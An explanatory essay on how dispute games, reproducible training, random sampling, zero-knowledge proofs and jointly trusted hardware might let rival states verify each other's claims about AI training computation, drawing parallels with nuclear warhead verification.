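# Who would referee disputes over AI training claims between rival states

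## How a dispute game settles a claim about AI training

A dispute game is a procedure for settling a disagreement about the result of a very long computation. The two parties narrow the disagreement to one small step, and a third party computes that step to see who was wrong. Computer scientists designed such games for customers who rent computing power from companies they have no reason to trust. Governments might also use them to check each other's AI development.

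Suppose two rival states have agreed to limit the computation used to train any one AI model. State A presents a new model and says that its training stayed under the limit, but State B does not believe it. State A has made a training claim, which is a statement about the data, code or amount of computation it used to train a model. State A is the prover because it has to support the claim, and State B is the challenger because it disputes the claim. The referee is whoever or whatever decides between them.

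As of December 2026, no such limit or referee exists. The United States and China do talk about AI. A first official channel opened in Geneva in May 2024 but did not survive the next change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to its being staffed by generalists without technical capacity, and judges that neither government yet has an institution with both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), though the White House announced a dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *US and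 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue is meant to share testing methods and set up a direct line for serious incidents. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these announcements sets a limit on training or names anyone to check one.

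In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot system for rerunning recorded AI computations on a rack of Nvidia chips. One of its examples of a checkable claim is that training follows agreed code and data. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available approaches and concluded that they vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing. The dispute game is one of the better understood approaches.

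### What the prover commits to

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Each step measures how far off the network's output is on a batch of data and shifts the weights slightly. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a dispute game for machine learning, treats a training run as a chain of states, $C_0 \to C_1 \to \dots \to C_n$. Each state holds the weights after a step and some extra numbers that the training algorithm carries along. The code, one state and the next batch of data completely determine the next state.

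State A's claim then becomes something quite definite: starting from $C_0$, this code and these data lead after one million steps to the weights of the new model. If that is true, anyone can count the computation, because it is a million times whatever one step takes. Now say that State A is lying and really ran two million steps. It cannot produce an honest chain of one million steps that ends in the weights it has. Somewhere in its record there must be a step whose result does not follow from its starting point, and the purpose of the game is to find it. (The starting weights need a rule of their own, for instance that a public random number generates them. Otherwise State A could do half of the training off the record and call the result $C_0$.)

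Before anyone can look for the false step, State A has to fix its record in place with commitments. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing the last digit of one weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. State A can therefore hand over the hash of a training state without revealing the weights, and cannot later swap that training state for another.

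With a single hash, State A would have to reveal the whole file to show that one particular number is in it. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. State A cuts the data into pieces and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. The root commits State A to every piece. To prove later that a piece belongs to the tree, State A reveals that piece and the neighboring hash at each level, and anyone can recompute the path and compare the result with the root. For 100,000 pieces, the path has 17 levels.

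### Narrowing the dispute

State B now reruns the training from $C_0$ with the same code and data and gets a different final hash. State A is unlikely to give its code and data to a rival, so where to do this rerun is a serious problem. We set that problem aside for now. The parties agree on the training state before step 1 but disagree on the training state after step 1,000,000. The game runs as follows.

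1. Both parties send the referee the hash of their state after step 500,000. If the two hashes match, the search moves to the second half of the run. If they differ, it moves to the first half.
2. The parties do the same at the midpoint of the remaining half, then of the remaining quarter, and so on. In the end one training step is left. They agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.
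3. That training step is itself a list of operations in a fixed order, mostly multiplications of large matrices. The parties bisect this list in the same way, until they reach one operation for which they agree on the inputs and disagree on the output.
4. The referee takes the inputs, carries out the operation and compares the hash of the result with the two hashes from the parties. At least one of them must be wrong, and the party that sent it loses.

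Step 4 is the one-step check. Each earlier round halves the disputed part of the computation, so a computation of $N$ steps takes about $\log_2 N$ rounds. A million training steps would take 20 rounds ($\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$). If each training step contains 100,000 operations, finding the disputed operation within a step takes another 17 rounds ($\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$). After 37 rounds, the parties have narrowed the dispute to one operation among a hundred billion. Doubling the length of the training run would add one round.

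Continuing to lie during the search does not help a dishonest party. Whatever hashes it sends, the remaining stretch always begins with a state on which both parties agree and ends with one on which they disagree. Since the honest party agrees only to true states, the last operation starts from true inputs, and the liar has claimed a false output. The same reasoning protects State A if its claim is true and State B has made up its objection. In that case the false output is State B's, and State B loses.

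### From rented servers to AI training

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a customer with a weak computer who sends the same job to several cloud servers and acts as referee if their answers differ. The paper shows that the customer gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the job's length, and the only cryptography required is a collision-resistant hash function. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum also built a prototype for Windows programs, Quin, and tested it on commercial clouds. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), calls the method refereed delegation, the name later authors use.

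*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes much the same game, developed independently, with a blockchain in the customer's place. Its system, TrueBit, runs on Ethereum, a public ledger maintained by a large network of computers. Because every computer in the network repeats every calculation, the network can process and verify no more than a typical smartphone. TrueBit therefore leaves the long computations to outside parties, and the network only checks the last step of a dispute and enforces the rules. A party that misses a deadline loses immediately. The prover can also send several hashes per round. With $c$ hashes, each round divides the disputed stretch by $c$ instead of by two, and the number of rounds falls to $\log N / \log c$. With a hundred hashes per round, the 37 rounds of the example fall to six.

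As far as motives go, the dispute game suits two hostile governments better than a crowd of strangers. Much of Teutsch and Reitwießner's TrueBit paper deals with getting people on an anonymous network to check each other's work, a problem that hardly arises between rival states. They thought it unrealistic to count on even one honest volunteer, so TrueBit has to plant deliberate errors, about one in every thousand tasks, and pay jackpots to those who find them. State B needs no jackpot because it already has every reason to look for errors in State A's record, and the game penalizes it for inventing them.

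The older games treat a computation as a sequence of processor instructions. This suits AI training poorly because a single state of the computation can fill many gigabytes and graphics chips (GPUs) carry out many operations in parallel. Arun and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn, redesigned the game around training steps and the operations within them. Their game is the two-stage search described above, with some changes to make it practical.

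One of the changes concerns hashing. A state of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds to hash on their test machine. At that rate, hashing the state after each of a million steps would take 174 days. In Verde the parties save states only at $N$ points during training. When a dispute comes up, they rerun the disputed stretch, save $N$ states within it, and repeat until they are down to one step. These reruns add up to

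$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots$$

of the original training, which is under 6% for $N = 20$ and under 1.1% for $N = 100$. The price is storage: a few hundred gigabytes for the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model in the first case and a few terabytes in the second. Plain bisection would correspond to $N = 2$. The sum is then 1, so each party would have to repeat an entire training run just to answer the referee's questions.

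The other change is that the parties write a short record for each operation inside the disputed step. The record lists the operation, where its inputs come from, where its outputs go, and the hashes of those inputs and outputs. A hash tree over these records gives the commitment for the whole step. The parties already sent that commitment during the first search, so neither can switch to a different set of records during the second.

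The referee then compares the two parties' records of the first operation on which they differ. If the records name different operations or connections, the referee looks up the right ones in the agreed program. If they give different hashes for an input, that input came either from the state before the step or from an earlier operation, and both parties have already committed to the same values there. The referee can therefore tell which hash is right from a path through the hash tree in the first case, or from the earlier operation's record in the second. The referee has to carry out the operation only if the records match in everything except the output.

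The referee's task can be very small. Teutsch and Reitwießner give the example of a disputed matrix product, in which each entry is a sum of many terms. The challenger names one entry it disputes and publishes the running totals that lead to its own value. The prover must then point to a place where one running total does not follow from the one before. The referee checks only one multiplication and one addition, so the machine that both sides would have to trust could be simpler.

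### Why two honest runs can differ

Two honest parties who run the same program on ordinary AI hardware often get different numbers, but everything so far assumes that their numbers match exactly.

The same sum can give different results on different chips because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times. It computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it rounds 100.8 up. A GPU splits a long sum among its many cores and then combines the partial sums, and chips with different numbers of cores or amounts of memory split it differently. Even the same chip can give different results if the data are arranged differently in its memory.

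Small discrepancies between different chips' results do not matter for most purposes, but they prevent a dispute game from working, because the smallest difference in a state produces an entirely different hash. Two honest parties with different chips could get different hashes at the first training step, and a referee with a third kind of chip might match neither of them.

The remedy in Verde is a software library, RepOps (short for "reproducible operators"), that fixes the order of additions. In matrix multiplication, the entries of the product do not depend on each other, so the chip can still compute them in parallel and in any order. Within each entry, however, RepOps adds the terms one after another in a set sequence. The chip loses some parallelism, but every chip that follows the same arithmetic standard returns the same bits.

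Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, use a different method, which trains in higher precision than the result needs, rounds after each intermediate computation, and records the rounding decisions so that a second party can repeat them. They got exact replication on three different Nvidia GPUs, with models of 23 million and 117 million parameters. Arun and colleagues object that errors may spread into the digits the method relies on, and that the records are large, at 18 megabytes per training step for a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Over a million steps that would come to 18 terabytes. Srivastava and colleagues' method slows training less than RepOps does, making it take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, compared with roughly 1.6 times for RepOps.

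### What Verde costs

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch, the usual software for such work, running on Nvidia's optimized routines. The table shows how much longer RepOps took.

| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
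| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Making training reproducible adds more overhead for small models, which give the chip too little to do in parallel, and on chips with little memory. The lowest overhead for training is 67%, for a billion-parameter model on the 40 GB A100. State A would incur roughly that overhead on every run that anyone might later dispute, because it cannot make a run reproducible afterwards. State B's rerun would then at least double the total computation.

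Refereed delegation still takes much less computation than the main alternative, a cryptographic proof of correct training. Such a proof would need no second run and almost no work from a referee, but Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as the training itself. They put the total overhead of refereed delegation with RepOps at less than a factor of ten. One existing proof system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a 125-million-parameter network, so proving a million steps at that rate would take more than 28 years.

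The experiments do not come close to training the kind of model that two governments would argue about. In the 2025 version, RepOps works only at 32-bit precision, while developers commonly train at lower precision to save memory and time. It guarantees matching results only when each party uses a single GPU, but large training runs use many. The 8-billion-parameter model did not fit on the test machines for full training, so the table gives only a fine-tuning figure for it. All four GPUs came from Nvidia. Arun and colleagues think the same principle, a fixed order for combining partial results, would work across many chips at once, but they leave that to future work. It probably would, but the table cannot show what resources a run large enough to fall under a treaty would need.

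Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes Verde's commercial use in Judge, a product that lets outsiders check the judgments of AI models. Gensyn also proposes a variant for training that needs less computation, in which the second party reruns only one randomly chosen stretch between two saved states of the model. A heavy financial penalty is supposed to make up for the lower chance of catching a cheat. This looks weak between rival states, because State A needs only one false step in its record to hide an extra million. If the record has a hundred stretches and State B checks one of them, State A gets away with it 99 times out of 100, and the penalty would have to be about a hundred times as large as what it stands to gain. A company can put down a deposit of that size, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a government.

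### What the game guarantees

Arun and colleagues guarantee that if one of the parties is honest, the referee accepts that party's output. An honest party is one that runs the agreed program correctly and answers the referee truthfully. If both parties lie and report different false results, the game exposes one of them, but the referee accepts the other's result. If both report the same false result, there is no dispute, so the referee does not examine the result. The guarantee also depends on the two technical conditions above, that honest runs match bit for bit and that nobody can find two states with the same hash.

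Gensyn says Verde shows that an output came from the declared model and data, but not whether the model is any good. For State A and State B, the dispute game can establish that a particular program, run on particular data for a million steps, produces a particular set of weights. It does not cover a second training run that State A never declared.

The remaining condition is a correct referee. Canetti and colleagues could take that for granted because their customer had only itself to convince and could do the last step on its own computer. Teutsch and Reitwießner explicitly assumed that the judges in their game always rule correctly, and added that any other "universally trusted computing mechanism" could take Ethereum's place. Neither state can play the customer's part, because neither would accept a verdict from the other's computer. Even after 37 rounds of narrowing the dispute, the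 liar wins if the referee gets the final comparison wrong. Between states, this one-step check would be only one of several tasks in which a referee could make a mistake.

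## The tasks a referee would have between states

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute game for neural networks that has no single referee. A coordinator stores the commitments, runs the clock and holds the parties' deposits. If a simple calculation cannot settle the last disputed operation, a committee votes on it. Two governments would have to agree on who does each of these jobs, and on who does others that a commercial system can skip because the customer supplies the program and the data. The table divides the work into six tasks.

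| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the commitments and the clock | Hashes from the prover, messages from both parties | A dated list that nobody can change unnoticed | Both sides with a copy each, a neutral registry or a blockchain |
| Fix the program and the tolerated numerical error | The prover's code, its chips and software, test measurements | A definition of a correct result | A joint technical commission, before training starts |
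| Obtain the disputed inputs | A challenge that names a place in the record | The data from that place, checked against their hash | The prover, who alone has them, delivering to a protected facility |
| Compute the step | The operation and its inputs | An output to compare with the claimed one | Anyone who may see the inputs |
| Rule when a party does not answer | The deadline and the message log | A default ruling | Whoever keeps the clock, under a rule in the treaty |
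| Tell a malfunction from cheating | A confirmed mismatch, fault logs, access to machines and staff | A finding of fact about the cause | Engineers from both sides, or inspectors |

### Records, rules and deadlines

State A has to hand over its commitments before it learns which parts of its record will be checked. Otherwise it could correct those parts and leave the rest false. Keeping the commitments takes little trust, because anyone can compare two copies. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes to send each commitment, a hash, down an optical fiber that splits to reach both parties. Each party stores the hash and records its arrival time itself, because a device that supplied the timestamp could hide stolen information in the last digits. If the parties disagree about when a hash arrived, a third copy at a neutral registry would settle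 the dispute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to produce such hashes at the cable that connects a data center to the outside world, though the method does not cover computers that State A has hidden.

Fixing the program is harder because, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), a hash mismatch "proves nothing" unless the parties also rule out rounding differences. They could do so by fixing everything that affects rounding. For running a finished model, Cankaya lists the chip model, the exact weights, how the work is divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size.

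Alternatively, they could accept small differences, as Yao and colleagues do. Anyone can calculate the worst-case rounding error for each operation from theory, but in practice the errors in language models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. When the worst-case limit was the only check, up to 2.4% of deliberate attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded. None succeeded against tighter limits based on measurements from four types of GPU.

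The committee applies these tighter limits, and Yao and colleagues assume that most of its members are honest. That assumption is weak if two rival states appoint equal numbers of members. Yao and colleagues also tested finished models, whereas in training any error that passes at one step affects all later ones. Tightening the limit leaves less room to cheat but produces more false alarms. Exact matching takes extra computing time, but that is probably worthwhile between rivals because it leaves no limit to argue about.

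Only State A can supply the disputed inputs, and it may not have kept them. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang say in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes. Saving them after each of a million steps would take 810 million gigabytes, so State A would have to save them at only some steps, as in Verde, and recompute the rest. In Cankaya's system, a prover whose data are missing or do not match the hash fails the challenge outright.

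A referee would need a rule for unanswered requests, because a state that is cheating would rather not answer than hand over data that expose it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat a missing or late answer as a failed check and never draw a replacement sample, since State A could otherwise refuse every sample that would expose it and wait for a harmless one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that states could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal as a breach of procedure.

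A computer can apply such a rule to companies automatically. But a government might blame a power failure or accuse its rival of cutting the connection, so somebody would have to decide which excuses to accept.

### Could anyone repeat the arithmetic?

There is a good argument that the one-step check needs no trusted machine, even though it looks like the task that most needs one. Once the parties have fixed the rounding, the calculation has only one right answer. If State A and State B publish the inputs of the disputed operation, the Brazilian government, a Swiss university or a newspaper can compute the output and catch a referee that announces a false one. In the version by Teutsch and Reitwießner, the last step is one multiplication and one addition, which a person could do on paper.

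This works when the inputs are open. *OVIG* (2026) describes a method for checking outsourced training. The model's owner publishes the starting weights, dataset and settings so that anyone can replay the run. TAO is also meant for models with public weights. If State A trained an open model on public data, it could settle a dispute in the same way.

The weights and data of a leading model are usually secret, however, and when they are, only those State A admits can repeat the calculation. State A might be willing to reveal the inputs of a single multiplication, which are just three numbers: a weight, the value it multiplies and the running total. (The hash tree would have to reach down to individual numbers.) But to narrow the dispute to that one multiplication, State B must first work out running totals of its own, which requires the weights and data.

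Even when the inputs are open, repeating the calculation does not show when a hash arrived, whether both sides had agreed to the program used, or why one of them gave a wrong number.

### The missing second runner

In the commercial games, the customer gives the code and data to both parties. Arun and colleagues want parties that are unlikely to collude or depend on the same data center, so that at least one is honest. Rival states have no such customer. State A wrote the program, and State B cannot run it without State A's code and data. When the referee asks for the hash of the training state after step 500,000, State B has nothing to send, so the search for the false step cannot begin.

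Cost is a lesser problem. Yao and colleagues assume that a challenger has about as much computing power as the prover. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite published estimates of $60–120 million for a training run like that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and State B would have to spend about as much on each run it repeated in full. A government could afford this for a few models a year.

A second company in State A could do the rerun and keep the secrets in the country, but State B would have no reason to believe the company. Cankaya assumes that in the worst case a government colludes with all its domestic companies.

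Several proposals therefore replace the second runner with a shared facility that takes in State A's code and data and releases only a verdict. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes rerunning part of the declared work in a data center that all parties trust not to leak, and calls this "a tall order".

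Such a facility would do much more than the referee in a dispute game. It would receive the inputs, do the challenger's computation and announce the result. If it reran the whole training, both sides could accept its answer, and nobody would need to search for a false step. But it would then have to be about as large as State A's cluster, or take much longer. A small facility can rerun only samples of the training. If State A rejected the result for a sample, State A and the facility could still play the dispute game over that part of the training.

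### What random samples can catch

The facility would rerun randomly chosen stretches of training between checkpoints, as in Gensyn's lower-compute variant of Verde, and compare the result at the end of each stretch with State A's commitment.

Neither side should be able to steer the choice of samples. In the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the challenger, here State B, picks a secret random number before training and hands over its hash. State B reveals the number, which determines the samples, only after State A's record is complete and State B has signed it, so State A cannot prepare for them. The hash prevents State B from changing the number after seeing the record.

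If a fraction $f$ of the record is false, one random sample misses the false part with probability $1-f$. The chance that $n$ samples catch it at least once is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

For $f = 0.1\%$, a 99% chance requires about 4,600 samples. As Cankaya notes, this number does not grow with the amount of computation being monitored. In a million-step run, 4,600 single-step samples are less than half a percent of the work, and the same number would be enough for a billion-step run.

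State A can hide a million extra steps behind one false step. Then $f$ is one in a million, and a sample of 4,600 steps has less than a 0.5% chance of including the false one. For a 99% chance, the facility would have to rerun 990,000 of the million declared steps. Sampling works for violations that recur throughout a run, such as banned data in every thousandth batch, but it is a poor way to enforce a limit on total computation unless something else reveals the extra work. Scher and Thiergart describe one such check, in which a data center accounts for its chips' working hours and shows that too few remain for a violation.

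### Malfunction or cheating

A failed check shows that two numbers differ. The cause could be a hidden violation, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in a chip, or a bug in the checking software. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these apart the attribution problem. The checks stop deterring State A if it can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if State B treats every mismatch as a violation.

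Even very reliable checks would regularly produce false alarms. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. Suppose there are one million checks a day and one in ten million fails for an innocent reason. That gives about one false alarm every ten days. If State A also committed one detectable violation a year, State B would face about 37 alarms that year, all but one of them false.

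Repeating a failed check helps if the checking was at fault. If errors in the two checks are independent, both will go wrong once in $10^{14}$ cases, or about once in 270,000 years at a million checks a day. Repetition does not help if State A's record is at fault, because a correct check will fail every time.

Faults of that kind are common in large training runs. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without any error signal. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that this could affect training every one to two weeks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate far more, between a hundred and a thousand events in a run of ten million GPU-hours. Part of the difference may come from faults that nobody notices. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that the training loss, the usual measure of a model's progress, often looks normal despite corrupted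 data.

At these rates, random sampling would often fail an honest State A. On the lower estimate, a hundred of a million steps contain a hardware fault, and 4,600 random samples would hit at least one of them with a probability of 37%. With a thousand such steps the probability is 99%, the same as for a cheat who falsified 0.1% of the record. A full dispute game would fail an honest State A even more often, because it always finds the first false step, whatever caused it.

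State A could look for faults before it commits to its record. Xia and colleagues recompute the operations in which errors do the most lasting damage, check other operations for unusual values and rerun suspicious steps. This increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76% for two models of about a billion parameters or fewer. But they aim to protect training from harmful errors, so some wrong numbers that do no harm to training would remain in the record.

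The pattern of errors might also reveal cheating. A flipped bit directly changes one number in one operation, whereas swapping in the weights from a million steps later changes nearly every weight. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a sophisticated cheat could make its changes look like natural faults. They list a statistical test to distinguish the two as an open problem, and say it first requires measuring how current chips fail. Such a test will probably be hard to design, because in *LLM-PRISM* the effects of a fault depended strongly on which machine was defective and where.

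Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends in a finding of error or malice. He doesn't specify what the investigation would involve, but it might begin with fault logs and end with inspectors removing a chip. Every step would give State B a closer look at State A's data center, so State B would have a reason to raise alarms. State B could even design its checking devices to fail on purpose, and Cankaya points out that each deliberate failure can leak one bit of secret information. He therefore proposes a limit on the number of faults, beyond which the device itself comes under suspicion.

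### Would zero-knowledge proofs remove the referee?

A zero-knowledge proof lets State A show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Anyone can check the proof, so the argument that the arithmetic needs no trusted referee would also hold for secret inputs. These proofs have required an enormous amount of computation, and Cankaya keeps them as a "plan B" until they mature.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that they estimate would add only 2–10% to the cost of training a leading model.

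1. Before training, State A publishes hashes of the model's design, the starting weights and the dataset.
2. During training, State A's chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. A separate device on the network cables hashes the messages between machines.
3. State B names a step and some random entries in its results. State A reruns the step on its own machines and proves that these entries follow from the committed inputs and agree with the device's record. State B can check the proof on a laptop in milliseconds.

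The design is cheap because State A proves very little of the run. For each large matrix product, the proof covers 4,605 random entries, so an error in 1% of the entries would be missed only once in $10^{20}$ cases. This makes proving a step about 82,000 times cheaper, but proving one complete step of a 405-billion-parameter model would still take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving all the steps in a run of 100,000 would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times the assumed training budget, so the proposal has State A prove only ten complete steps and 10,600 smaller pieces.

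| Expense | Share of a $100 million training budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training reproducible | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proofs in answer to challenges | About 0.33% | Estimate |

The largest item is exact reproducibility, which a dispute game also needs. The measurements do not include splitting single layers across several chips, which the largest runs usually do. With existing software, this splitting could add another 6–10% to the time per step.

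The paper's title overstates what it presents, which is a design with thirteen open problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think this design could lead to a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes how to change the weights, for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. If that turns out to be impossible, the researchers would have to redesign the protocol. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models that use only some of their parts for each word, all of which are increasingly common among leading developers.

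If the proof works, it will replace two of the referee's six tasks, because State A can keep the disputed inputs to itself and nobody else has to compute the step. State B also no longer needs a second runner for the sampled steps.

The referee's other tasks remain. The design depends on a public ledger and a clock, and on State B signing off the record before it reveals its random number. Both sides have to approve the program that checks the proofs and a description of how each type of chip rounds. If no proof arrives, somebody has to declare that State A has failed the check. The cause of a failure would be no easier to establish. If one of an honest State A's chips miscalculated a step, the recorded result would not follow from the inputs, so State A could not prove the step and the hardware fault would look like a refusal to answer.

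The two states would also have to rely on the device on the network cables. Without it, State A could make up a consistent record of a training run that never took place. The device also counts the training steps, so it would reveal if State A ran a million extra steps on the monitored machines. The proofs would almost certainly miss the one false step in the record.

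## Hardware that both sides could trust

State A and State B might both have to rely on several machines, including the device on the network cables, the computer that does the one-step check, and any cluster that reruns samples of the training. Each has a trusted computing base, meaning the hardware and software that must work correctly for a party to rely on the result.

State B fears a machine that passes false records, while State A fears one that sends its weights or data to State B. Nuclear inspections raise the same two problems, and Kütt and Glaser (2019) give the usual names for the two checks in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. Authentication is the inspector's check that the device reports true results, and certification is the host's check that it leaks nothing. State A also has some interest in authentication,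 since a rigged machine could reject an honest record.

These checks interfere with each other, because whichever side builds or stores the machine could alter it. A host that builds the device and controls the room can rig it to show a green light on demand, according to a remark quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). If the inspector supplies the device instead, the host cannot be sure what else it records. The inspector would learn most by taking the device apart after the measurement, but by then it may contain secrets, so the host has good reason to refuse.

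### Why advanced chips fail the test

If the two states bought a current AI chip and tried to check that it was sound, they would have no design to compare it with. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that the design and manufacturing process are trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, and that the governments behind these companies would treat disclosure as an economic and perhaps a military risk.

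They could not recover the drawing from the chip either. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. Engineers can photograph one layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and photograph the next, but Harack and colleagues are unsure whether this would work for a whole chip.

The states might destroy a few chips from a batch and use the rest. This helps only if the chips are alike, and there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. How much that matters depends on how many chips a saboteur has to alter. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand. If a saboteur needs 1,000 altered devices, the chance that at least one of them lands in the sample is

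$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Sampling is a real obstacle to hiding a large training run from on-chip monitors, because that would take many altered chips. Rigging a referee would require altering only the chip inside it, and sampling has a 0.1% chance of catching a single altered device.

Some alterations to a chip would not show up in a photograph. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing its dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no components and left the layout as it was, so an electron microscope has little chance of detecting the change. Cankaya concludes that the field should largely give up on advanced processors that both rivals would trust and look for designs that need no shared chip.

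Harack and colleagues see one remaining possibility, which is to use chips with a single layer and much larger transistors, because engineers can reliably image them. Such chips are far too slow to train or rerun a modern model, so they are useful only if the part of the job that needs joint trust is small.

### Thirty years of warhead measurements

Arms control researchers have worked on this problem since around 1990. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, keeps the data inside and shows only whether the object passed.

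From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such a device in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted to put surplus plutonium from weapons programs under permanent IAEA monitoring without revealing secrets to the inspectors. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, recalls that the participants first looked for a measurement that could not pick up classified information at all, and found none. They settled on an information barrier that answered three questions:

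- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the plutonium weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240?
- Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

The prototype was a large box that showed a green light for yes and a red light for no. In its secure mode, it shut down if anyone opened it.

The harder question was who should supply the equipment. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes what would have happened if the IAEA had done so. The United States and Russia would have examined the equipment using secret methods, and the IAEA would then have had to make sure they had not tampered with it. Either country could have kept the equipment, or rejected it without giving a reason. The three parties agreed that they would have to design, build, test and keep authenticating it together, but they were still debating how to do this when the project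 ended.

Accounts differ on how close they came. The working group's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job, and Shea attributes the end of the project to the Bush and Putin administrations, which had less interest in it than their predecessors. Mayhew also thinks politics was the main cause, but he lists authentication among the problems still open in 2002. American and Russian laboratories went on developing the prototype, and demonstrations in 2009 and 2010 satisfied Russian security officials that it leaked nothing. The IAEA never authenticated it, which it would have to do before any inspector could use it. The measurement seems to have been ready, but inspectors still lacked a reason to trust the device's green light.

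Britain and Norway tried joint design from the start. Their project began in 2007 and was the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They built two prototypes to one agreed design, one in each country (Hoibraten, 2011). Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that they tested the device on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved it, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. In the laboratory it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium. They wrote one version of the software in a high-level programming language and another in assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions, to find out which was easier to authenticate.

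They nevertheless call the result a research tool and say it would be challenging to use in the field. One reason is that in a 2010 exercise, the British hosts told the Norwegian inspectors so little about the building and the containers that the inspectors could not rule out a faked measurement, however good the device. Britain and Norway are also allies, so the project was a weak test of whether rivals could design a device together.

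By 2019, three decades of research had not produced a device that a host would allow near a real warhead and an inspector would trust. Kütt and Glaser blamed the electronics, which had grown complicated even though everyone praised simplicity. One American system from the time of the Trilateral Initiative used five computers, and its successor ran on Windows XP.

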